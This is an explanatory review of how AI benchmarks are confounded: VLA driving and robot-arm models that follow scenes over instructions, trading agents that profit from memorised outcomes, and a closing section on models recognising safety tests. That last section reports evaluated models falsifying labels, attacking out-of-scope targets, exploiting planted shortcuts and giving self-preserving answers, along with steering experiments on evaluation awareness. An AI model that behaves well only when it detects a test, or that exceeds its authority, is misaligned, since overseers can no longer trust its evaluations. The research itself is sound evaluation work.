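Newer driving systems called vision-language-action models often produce a written explanation along with a planned path. These explanations seem to offer a way to check whether a system is responding to the road. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models and three general-purpose models that work with images and text.

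The benchmark uses 850 nuScenes scenes and sorts the visible objects by their effect on the car. An object is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or direction. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic change within half a second. All other visible objects are distractors. At a junction, for example, a green light may be active, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing dormant, and a parked car a distractor.

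Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about these objects, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also constructed a reference path for the car in 1,000 of the altered situations. A language model drafted the scene descriptions, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. A later check of 365 questions found errors in 0.82%.

The best model, a general-purpose one without special training for driving, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four of the 13 models did worse than guessing. Training for driving seems to have made models worse at answering these questions. Four of the driving models share an underlying language model with one of the general-purpose models, and scored 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points lower than their counterparts.

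Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was nearly uncorrelated with error in predicting the actual path (correlation −0.1). UniDrive-VLA predicted the path best, with an error of 0.68 m, but came seventh on the questions. WiseAD answered only 39.4% correctly, yet Chembu and colleagues single it out as the only model whose paths adapted sensibly to the altered situations.

The correlation is weaker evidence than these individual cases. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The path error is also an open-loop measure on nuScenes, so it has the faults already described. In the altered situations, the models received the change as text while the camera images stayed the same. A model that kept to its original path may have failed to act on a sentence but might still respond to a real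 red light.

A more direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the path changes. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with text that recommended conflicting actions. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path stayed the same in every version of the test, and OpenREAD's stayed the same whenever it was given the images. In that scene at least, the written reasoning did not determine either model's planned path.

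In other work, reasoning does change decisions, but not necessarily by drawing attention to the right objects. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five models on videos of road accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed. One version of each model first had to explain how the accident could have been avoided. With this step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7%, but kept its speed in only 45.1% of the cases where it should have, down from 59.3%. It also became more likely to report an accident when there was none. Most of the other models also became more cautious.

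If the explanations had helped the models find the cause of the danger, hiding that cause should have changed their decisions more often than hiding something irrelevant. But Oh and Lee found that the models changed their decisions about equally often in both cases. People changed theirs only when the researchers hid an object that had contributed to the accident.

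## Robot arms that repeat memorised movements

Vision-language-action models can control both cars and robot arms. The model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the arm's next movements. Developers usually start with a model that can already process images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating the arm by remote control. The instruction is supposed to determine which task the arm does, but on the field's most widely used benchmark, an arm can score nearly as well by repeating the movement it practised in each scene as by following the instruction.

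### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a single arm, divided into four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where things are, the Object suite varies which object the arm must pick up, the Goal suite varies what it must do, and the Long suite combines several steps. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training. In the usual test, the trained model attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 recent models with average success rates between 96.9% and 99.4%.

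Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success criterion. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A fixed movement that worked in the demonstrations will therefore usually work in the test.

### How the scene gives away the task

People who collect robot demonstrations typically choose a task, set up a scene for it, and record the task many times. The choice of task is then a common cause of the scene and the instruction.

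```
              K  (chosen task)
             / \
            v   v
            V   L
       (scene)  (instruction)
             \ /
              v
              A  (arm's movement)
```

As in the grass-and-sand maze, the only uncertainty in the causal diagram is which variables influence the action. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene appears with only one task, so a model can predict the instruction from the scene alone.

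Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with information theory. H(L | V) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. The information that the instruction and the movement share, beyond what the scene already provides, cannot exceed it:

I(A; L | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | V, A) ≤ H(L | V).

If each scene has one instruction, H(L | V) is zero and the words add no information. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, as in the Goal suite, H(L | V) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *APT* (2026) shows that the best policy that sees only the scene has a prediction loss at most H(L | V) higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. The paper argues that training favours the scene-only policy because it is simpler. The bound establishes only that ignoring the words barely raises the loss when H(L | V) is small, not that a network will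 ignore them.

Lian and colleagues measured the cost by training a model with every instruction hidden.

| Success rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |

The model without instructions did almost as well as the model with them on three of LIBERO's four suites. On the fourth, Goal, it succeeded about as often as an arm that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly. Results on the other three suites therefore provide little evidence about whether a robot follows instructions.

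The Goal suite does require the arm to use the instruction, but the objects barely move between runs, so the arm could learn one fixed movement for each instruction without checking where anything is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) is about this reverse fault, in which an instruction shortcut overrides what the cameras show.

### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

Two extensions of LIBERO appeared in October 2025. For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues tested the open-source model OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. They changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They reported that success rates fell from above 90% on standard LIBERO to 0% under some of the changes.

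Moving an object had one of the largest effects. OpenVLA and π0 failed once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for the old location. In individual runs, it also closed its gripper on empty air after the researchers had removed the target, and picked up a can of alphabet soup that they had put in place of the salad dressing. The arm could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when one instruction combined them.

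For LIBERO-Plus, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, some of them variants of one another, under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates of three of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
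| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |

Six of the ten models fell below a 30% success rate when the camera moved, and three did so when the arm started in a different pose. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped. OpenVLA-OFT, which has one, succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a changed viewpoint, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

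These failures are consistent with a memorised movement, because the same motions end in a different place if the arm starts in a different place. But they could have other causes. For example, the network may fail to locate the objects after a change of viewpoint, much as the Atari agents failed to recognise a recoloured boxer.

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models coped with new wording because they were not using the words, and concluded from later tests that models tend to ignore instructions completely. That conclusion is too strong for the whole group, because a model that ignored the words would lose nothing when they changed, yet π0 lost 33 points and OpenVLA lost 50. Some of this loss may come from the Goal suite, where a model has to use the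 instruction. The conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT better, which lost only 16 points.

### Meaningless and changed instructions

The most informative tests change the instruction itself, because the robot is supposed to follow it. In the crudest version, Zhou and colleagues replaced the sentence about the salad dressing with the meaningless string "xxx", and the arm still made nearly the same movement and reached for the salad dressing.

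*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models on all of LIBERO without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% on the Object suite, but only 10.0% on Goal. Fei and colleagues also found no real change on Object, but they report a significant drop only on Long, where Fang and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.0%. Fang and colleagues' result is easier to believe, because only the instruction specifies which of the ten Goal tasks to do.

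π0's large drop might mean that it reads its instructions, or that an empty instruction is an input it has never met. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every instruction became a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of runs on Object, though in only 5.4% on Goal. The modification makes the comparison inexact.

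Meaningless instructions are also a limited test because there is no right response to them. A person who found a blank note beside a single dirty pan might reasonably wash the pan. If an arm carries on when given the instruction "xxx", the scene is enough to trigger the movement, but the arm might still follow a clear instruction to do something else.

To find that out, an experimenter has to keep the scene fixed and ask for a different task that is possible in it. If v is the scene and ℓ′ the new instruction, two probabilities matter:

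P(arm does the new task | do(L = ℓ′), V = v)

P(arm does the old task | do(L = ℓ′), V = v)

Fei and colleagues tested this with changed instructions, such as "pick up the tomato sauce" instead of "pick up the alphabet soup". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm often moved towards the original target. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks, and measured both probabilities. They also recorded which objects the gripper touched, whether or not it finished the task.

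| Model | Does the new task | Does the old task | Touches the new target | Touches the old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

The low rates for the new task are ambiguous on their own, because the arm had never practised that task in that scene and may have been unable to do it. The rates for the old task remove much of the ambiguity, because OpenVLA-OFT completed it in more than three quarters of the runs. Mere confusion cannot explain this, just as it could not explain why the CoinRun agent reliably ran to the end of the level.

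Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from the scene in the 15 tasks of their Spatial group. With the same new instructions, the three models' average success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The arms could already do some of these tasks, but the familiar object had drawn them away. The remaining failures may reflect a lack of skill.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar test of π0.5 over 5,400 runs. When the instruction came from another task valid in the same scene, π0.5 did the instructed task in 28% of runs, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The tasks differ from those in LIBERO-CF, so the rates are not directly comparable, but in both experiments the arm did the usual task at least as often as the instructed one.

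### Scores in 2026

The collapses that Fei and colleagues found are no longer typical. Several models trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, but not on the altered versions, now succeed in about 80% or more of LIBERO-Plus runs. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 80.03% for a version of the ABot-M0 model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.95% and 81.14% for two models on a 15% sample of the benchmark. Liang and colleagues' CogACT2 reached 94.6%. It succeeded in 93.0% of runs with a changed starting pose and 91.1% with a changed camera, compared with 6.6% and 15.8% for π0.

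A model can make these gains without getting better at following instructions. Yu and colleagues raised one model's score from 65.27% to 79.95% without changing its architecture or its robot data. They trained it to predict a compact description of a future image instead of generating the image itself. This probably improved how the model interpreted images, but it did nothing to separate the instruction from the scene.

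LIBERO-PRO includes changes that do separate them. Liang and colleagues compiled results for 12 models, including the following:

| Model | LIBERO-Plus | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT2 | 94.6% | 87.7% | 98.9% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Flex-π | 88.6% | 87.3% | 98.3% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 97.6% | 11.0% | 29.0% |
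| π0.5 | 84.4% | 85.4% | 95.5% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| OpenWAM-α | 69.2% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 23.7% | 23.6% |

This progress has only partly extended to following instructions. CogACT2 scores highest of the 12 models on new tasks but still fails two times out of three. Flex-π does much better than OpenWAM-α on LIBERO-Plus but follows a changed instruction far less often.

The overall LIBERO-PRO score does not show this, because it averages the last four columns. An arm that perfectly repeated its memorised movements would score about 100% with restyled objects and reworded instructions, and about 0% with moved objects and new tasks, which averages to about 50%. The 12 models' averages range from 41.6% to 63.2%.

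Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, give π0.5's success rate on new tasks as 0.75%, which they calculated from the first published LIBERO-PRO results. Liang and colleagues give 25.3%. Neither paper explains the difference, so comparing CogACT2's 33.5% with the 0.75% figure could overstate progress.

The clearest improvement in following instructions comes from Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that reasons in words before each movement. Tang and colleagues trained it by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. On standard LIBERO, it succeeded less often than π0.5 (74.4% compared with 96.9%). But it succeeded in 57.4% of runs when the researchers gave it a new task in a familiar scene, and in 57.5% when they swapped the objects' positions.

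This model had also been trained in the same LIBERO scenes, where the layout is usually enough to identify the task, so it could have used the same shortcut, but it evidently relied on it much less. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task, rather than imitating demonstrations, may explain the difference. The two systems also differ in size, original training and method of control, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. At the setting used in these tests, the reasoning takes about four seconds before each movement, even on very fast hardware.

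### Robustness and obedience

Changing the camera or lighting tests robustness, meaning whether the arm still succeeds when something irrelevant to the task changes. An arm that ignores its instructions can pass such a test if it sees well enough to carry out its usual task. Rewording the instruction also tests robustness, because the old movement remains correct. Only a new instruction in the same scene tests whether the arm follows the scene instead of the words, because the two then call for different movements.

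Tang and colleagues found that π0.5 scores 11.2 points lower on LIBERO-Plus than on standard LIBERO, and the reasoning model 12.2 points lower. A researcher with only those figures would correctly conclude that the two are about equally robust, but might never learn that one of them mostly ignores a new task.

Differences in success rates between kinds of change are also weak evidence about causes. In the RoboSeed evaluation, ABot-M0 succeeded in 60.77% of runs with a changed starting pose and 65.67% with a changed camera, but 94.92% with changed lighting. Ma and colleagues caution that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so the comparison does not establish causality. The lower scores therefore do not show that the model lacks spatial reasoning. Ma and colleagues add that the results do not show that the model understands all variations in language, although it scored 83.86%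 on reworded instructions.

Swapping instructions avoids the problem of unequal difficulty because the instructions are compared in the same scene, but the score still needs a baseline. In Liang and colleagues' RoboTwin-Instr test, the first camera images and the robot's state are identical within each group of runs, and only the instruction varies. CogACT2 scored highest of nine models, averaging 61.2%. When the instruction was either to press a stapler or to lift it, CogACT2 succeeded every time, whereas an arm that always did the same thing could not exceed 50%. When two objects differed in colour, shape, size or picture, CogACT2 chose and handled the right one in 63.1% of runs, not far above the same 50%.

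In another part of the test, the arm had to stack red, green and blue blocks in whichever of six orders the instruction specified. CogACT2, the best model, succeeded in 10.8% of runs. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because it succeeds in 92.5% of runs on the ordinary task of stacking three blocks. If the six orders are equally common, an arm that always used the same order with that reliability would score about 15%, so CogACT2's score here is no evidence that the instruction affected the order.

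### Making the instruction matter

One remedy works on a model that has already been trained. Fang and colleagues calculate the movement twice, once with the instruction and once from the scene alone, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_scene + ω (a_instruction − a_scene).

With ω above 1, the words influence the movement more than they normally would. When a separately trained model supplied the scene-only movement, this raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks in LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut the rate at which it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The old-task rate fell by about 25 points but success rose by less than 9, so suppressing the habit does not by itself supply the missing skill. On real robots, success rose by an average of 17.2 points.

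Lian and colleagues instead change the training. They reward the policy when the instruction can be recovered better from its internal representation of the action than from the scene alone. Their method raised average success on four tasks in another simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. Those tasks do not test different instructions in the same scene, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the policy follows instructions.

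A more direct approach is to change the training data so that the scene no longer determines the movement. Liang and colleagues did this by generating artificial movements from still photographs, pairing the same photograph with many instructions, such as touching one object or approaching another from the left. Adding this data to the training of a smaller-scale version of CogACT2 raised its RoboTwin-Instr score from 51.7% to 55.2%. Training the model to answer questions about where objects are in the same photographs, without any movements, gave only 41.3%.

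## Language-model agents that know the outcome or know they are being tested

A language-model trading agent is a program that gives a language model share prices and news, asks it what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker or simulator. Developers usually judge the agent by a backtest, in which it trades through a past period as if it were the present. But a language model is trained on text written up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If the cutoff falls after the test period, the training text may include reports of which shares rose.

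The training text does not have to contain the test. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, give the example of a sentence reporting that the chip designer NVIDIA surged 190% in 2023 because of an AI boom. A model that has read it can buy NVIDIA at the start of 2023 without judging any news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe such leaks as a back-door path:

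```
              W  (events after the
             / \    decision date)
            v   v
            D   Y
  (later text   (share's return)
  in training)
            |
            v
            A  (agent's trade)
```

When a language-model agent is tested on past markets, events after the trade cause both the return and the text that the model learned from. The agent's trade can therefore match the return even if the agent learned nothing from the news in its prompt. This is cue confounding, with the model's memory as the cue. The cue is not available in live trading, because no training text reports future prices.

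Language models remember a great deal about past markets. Li and colleagues asked three models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, and average accuracy ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes work in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training cutoff but none from after it. Researchers have separately tested whether agents trade on such memories by moving the test period past the cutoff, hiding the companies' identities, and altering the news.

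### Trading after the cutoff

Li and colleagues ran five published trading agents on shares in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the middle six months of 2021 with the second half of 2024 because the market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) were 51% to 62% lower.

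A weaker market cannot explain this, but the return only halved, which does not support the paper's claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero". In another of the paper's tests, from July 2024 to June 2025, the TradingAgents system earned 59% on NVIDIA, compared with 28% for holding the share.

Half a year is also too short to measure skill well. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that over periods of about a year, the 95% confidence interval for an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the period's length, so it would be about 5.5 units for half a year. All five agents in *Profit Mirage* declined, but they shared a model and traded in the same two periods, so their declines are not independent evidence.

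Wang's own benchmark addresses luck by repeating runs. Six models traded 56 large US shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026, in a total of 91 runs. Runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

To separate skill from a rising market, Wang fitted each run's daily return above the interest on Treasury bills, r, to four factors:

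r = α + β₁(market) + β₂(size) + β₃(growth) + β₄(momentum) + error.

The β terms measure how far the agent held the market, small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha, the remainder, is the part of the return that might reflect skill at picking shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. A non-significant alpha in a single run is only weak evidence against skill, because the standard error was about 7 percentage points a year, so only an edge of about 14 points would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which is stronger evidence that the agent had little or no skill.

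Future information can also enter a backtest without the model remembering anything, as it can in hospital records. Wang's 56 companies are large today, and holding equal amounts of each in 2020 would have earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index. The timing of news can also let in future information. A simple rule that bought after good company news and sold after bad appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when each headline became available only at its time of publication. The difference came mostly from 178 headlines published after the market closed.

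### Why a fall at the cutoff is ambiguous

Even with unlimited data, comparing scores before and after the cutoff would not isolate memory. Zhang and Stadie write a model's average error m on questions from a given date as

m = m₀ − L,

where m₀ is the error it would make using only legitimate knowledge and L is the reduction from leaked outcomes. After the cutoff, L is zero. Before it, the scores reveal only the difference between m₀ and L, and m₀ also changes over time, because a model knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later. Stale knowledge can therefore look like lost memory. GPT-4o's knowledge was already nine months old when the later period in *Profit Mirage* began, so some of the decline may have this cause.

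Zhang and Stadie observed the effect in forecasting questions. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. They also prove that a model can leak answers and have the same score before and after its cutoff, so equal scores don't rule out leakage.

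The remedies need information from outside the backtest. One kind is an exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there indicates a leak. Another is the error of a second model that has not seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Leakage is then measured by taking the increase in the audited model's error from before the cutoff to after it and subtracting the second model's increase on the same questions.

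To check that these methods work, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. They measured error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Stating the outcomes reduced this error by 0.063 with 64 documents per question and by about 0.01 with a single document. Because the difference is squared, even a faint memory of the outcome can noticeably reduce the error. A memory that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome leaves (1 − w)² of the original error, so moving halfway removes 75% of it.

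Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of a leak. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that other GPT models had made in real time, but that estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also compared GPT-5.5 and three other leading models with controls from different developers. None of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff, though these comparisons could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11.

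### Hiding the company's name

An agent that cannot tell which company it is trading should not be able to recall what happened to that company. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried hiding the company's identity from GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. The model judged whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, and a simulated portfolio bought the shares or bet against them for a day. In one version, they replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah".

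| Average daily return | With names | Names hidden | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff, headlines from the web | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
| Before cutoff, Thomson Reuters headlines | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
| After cutoff, headlines from the web | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| After cutoff, Thomson Reuters headlines | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

On headlines from before its training cutoff, the model did better with company names hidden, although knowing the outcome should have helped it when the names were visible. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the headline. When the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, the model called the news bad for Allergan with the name visible and good with it hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six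 months later. The model may have remembered the collapse, which would have led it to the wrong prediction for a one-day trade.

Hiding names therefore affects both look-ahead and distraction. The return with names minus the return without them equals the benefit of look-ahead plus the effect of distraction, which can be negative. Look-ahead is impossible after the cutoff, so if distraction had the same effect in both periods, subtracting the later gap from the earlier one would isolate the benefit of look-ahead. This gives a benefit of 0.03 percentage points a day for the Thomson Reuters headlines but a loss of 0.11 points for the web headlines. Knowing the next day's return should not lower returns, so either the effect of distraction changed between the periods or the data are too noisy for the subtraction.

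Masking can also remove evidence that a good analyst would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of layoff announcements, which can become identical when placeholders replace the company and the number of jobs, even if the originals were very different. A lower return after masking could therefore mean that the agent can no longer recall the outcome or that it lost useful information.

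How well masks work is also uncertain. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models picked the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases after masking, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. A drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a company. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), however, reports that the best of ten models named the right share within five guesses only 10.2% of the time. The results do not conflict, because the tests used different masks and choosing from four candidates is much easier than naming a company unprompted. A model that recognises a company may also not remember its returns.

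Wang ran agents with and without real names and dates, and separately asked the models what they remembered. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how shares had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Yet adding names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs with different models, real names raised returns by 1.3 percentage points on average, and in 38 of the pairs the agent with names was more exposed to the market. The agents with names mostly just held more shares, which raises returns only when the market rises. This comparison would understate the role of memory if the agents could work out the hidden names and dates.

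*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also tests for memory, but without masking anything. It estimates how likely a model is to know each outcome already and checks whether its forecasts are better where that likelihood is high. For companies' capital spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in that likelihood strengthened the forecasts' predictive effect by about 12%. The pattern disappeared after the training cutoff, as expected if memory caused it.

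### Altering the news

An agent that recalls the outcome should make the same choice even when the evidence changes. Li and colleagues tested this on 30 dates for each of ten large US companies. They altered or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random sequences, and changed financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which the researchers took as evidence of memorisation.

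However, predictions can stay the same for other reasons. Suppose an agent with no memory of the outcomes predicts a rise 80% of the time. If it made two independent predictions from unrelated inputs, they would still agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Some of the changes may also have been too minor to justify a different decision. All the dates were before the cutoff, so the test does not show how often predictions stay the same when the agent cannot remember the outcome. Repeating the test with dates after the cutoff would measure that rate, and reversing the news would show whether predictions move in the right direction.

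FactFin, a proposed remedy, has the model write trading rules as code instead of making each decision itself. Only 24% to 34% of its predictions stayed the same, but FactFin selects rules partly to keep that share low. Its returns after the cutoff are better evidence. They were higher than those of nine other systems on all six assets, though over a single year.

In Wang's study, removing the headlines changed total returns by −0.3 percentage points on average (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). Giving each share another company's headlines changed them by −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to 1.1). All five models that traded actively did respond to the news, preferring shares with positive headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns (rank correlation 0.004). Evidence with no predictive value can therefore change an agent's decisions without changing its profits.

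Decisions to sell, by contrast, did not depend on the headlines. The agents sold 31.4% of the shares they held that had recent bad news when they could see the headlines, and 31.2% when Wang hid them. They were apparently reacting to prices.

### Recognising a safety test

A model can also score well because it knows that it is being tested. Safety researchers often give a model an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its authority, and record whether it does. An artificial scenario may contain signs that it is a test, such as a conveniently placed password.

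```
              E  (decision to run a test)
             / \
            v   v
            H   C
   (chance to   (signs of
   misbehave)    a test)
             \ /
              v
              B  (model's behaviour)
```

The grass-and-sand maze has the same confound. A model may behave well because it recognizes a real opportunity to misbehave (H) and declines it, or because it detects signs of a test (C). In the second case, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Cases with an opportunity to misbehave and no signs of a test would distinguish the two explanations, but an artificial test set may contain none.

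*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Its source was the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. Such recognition has since become a serious problem for evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the evaluation group Apollo Research, which read the model's written reasoning. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

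In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it often recognised the tests and there was little time for testing. OpenAI says that tests that a model recognises can be treated like contaminated ones, which a model has seen in training. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed still more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to its system card (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

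These rates cover only what a model writes down. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI warns that written reasoning may not stay legible as training continues. A model may also mention a test without acting any differently.

Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before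 exceeding their authority.

### More realistic tests

Building a test from real work can reduce the signs that it is a test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. A language model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, far below Apollo's figures but above Sol's 2.8% and the 0.76% in the original traffic.

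Serious misbehaviour was rare for both models, with 73 flagged cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, 53% fewer. The gap had been much larger in an artificial test with a planted, unauthorised shortcut, which Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Test recognition could explain part of the difference between the two results, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and in what counted as misbehaviour. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers would have to present the same opportunity to misbehave with and without the signs of a test.

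OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only cases where neither model had mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes stated awareness of the evaluation a less likely explanation for the improvement. However, the filter does not remove cases where a model recognised the evaluation without saying so, and the excluded tasks may have differed from the others in ways that affect behaviour.

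### Suppressing the signal inside the model

When researchers can access a model's internal activity, they can try to intervene on recognition itself. They compare the activity during tests with that during ordinary conversations and find a direction v that distinguishes the two. While the model runs, they then change its internal state h to

h′ = h + αv,

with the sign of α chosen to strengthen or weaken the signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to six models whose weights are public.

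*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to check a test of whether models favour their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, weakening the signal barely changed the rate of self-preserving answers. Strengthening it reduced the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of responses with words suggesting awareness of a test rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Recognising a test can apparently improve this model's behaviour, but the model probably did so too rarely in the original test to affect the score much. The result could be different for a model that recognises tests more often.

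Suppression did change the results in another experiment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that altering the signal in Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at telling tests from deployment and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random changes to the model's internal state had neither effect, so the increase was not simply the result of disturbing the model. But the alteration also modestly reduced accuracy on general tasks, so it affected more than the model's ability to recognize tests.

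This makes suppression an imperfect version of setting C in the diagram. Tests differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, so the direction v may also encode how formal, suspicious or dangerous a request seems. If weakening v makes a model less cautious in general, the model will misbehave more even if recognition did not affect the original result. Researchers could check for this by applying the same change in ordinary conversations that the model does not mistake for tests. Removing recognition should have little effect there, so a large change in behaviour would suggest a side effect.

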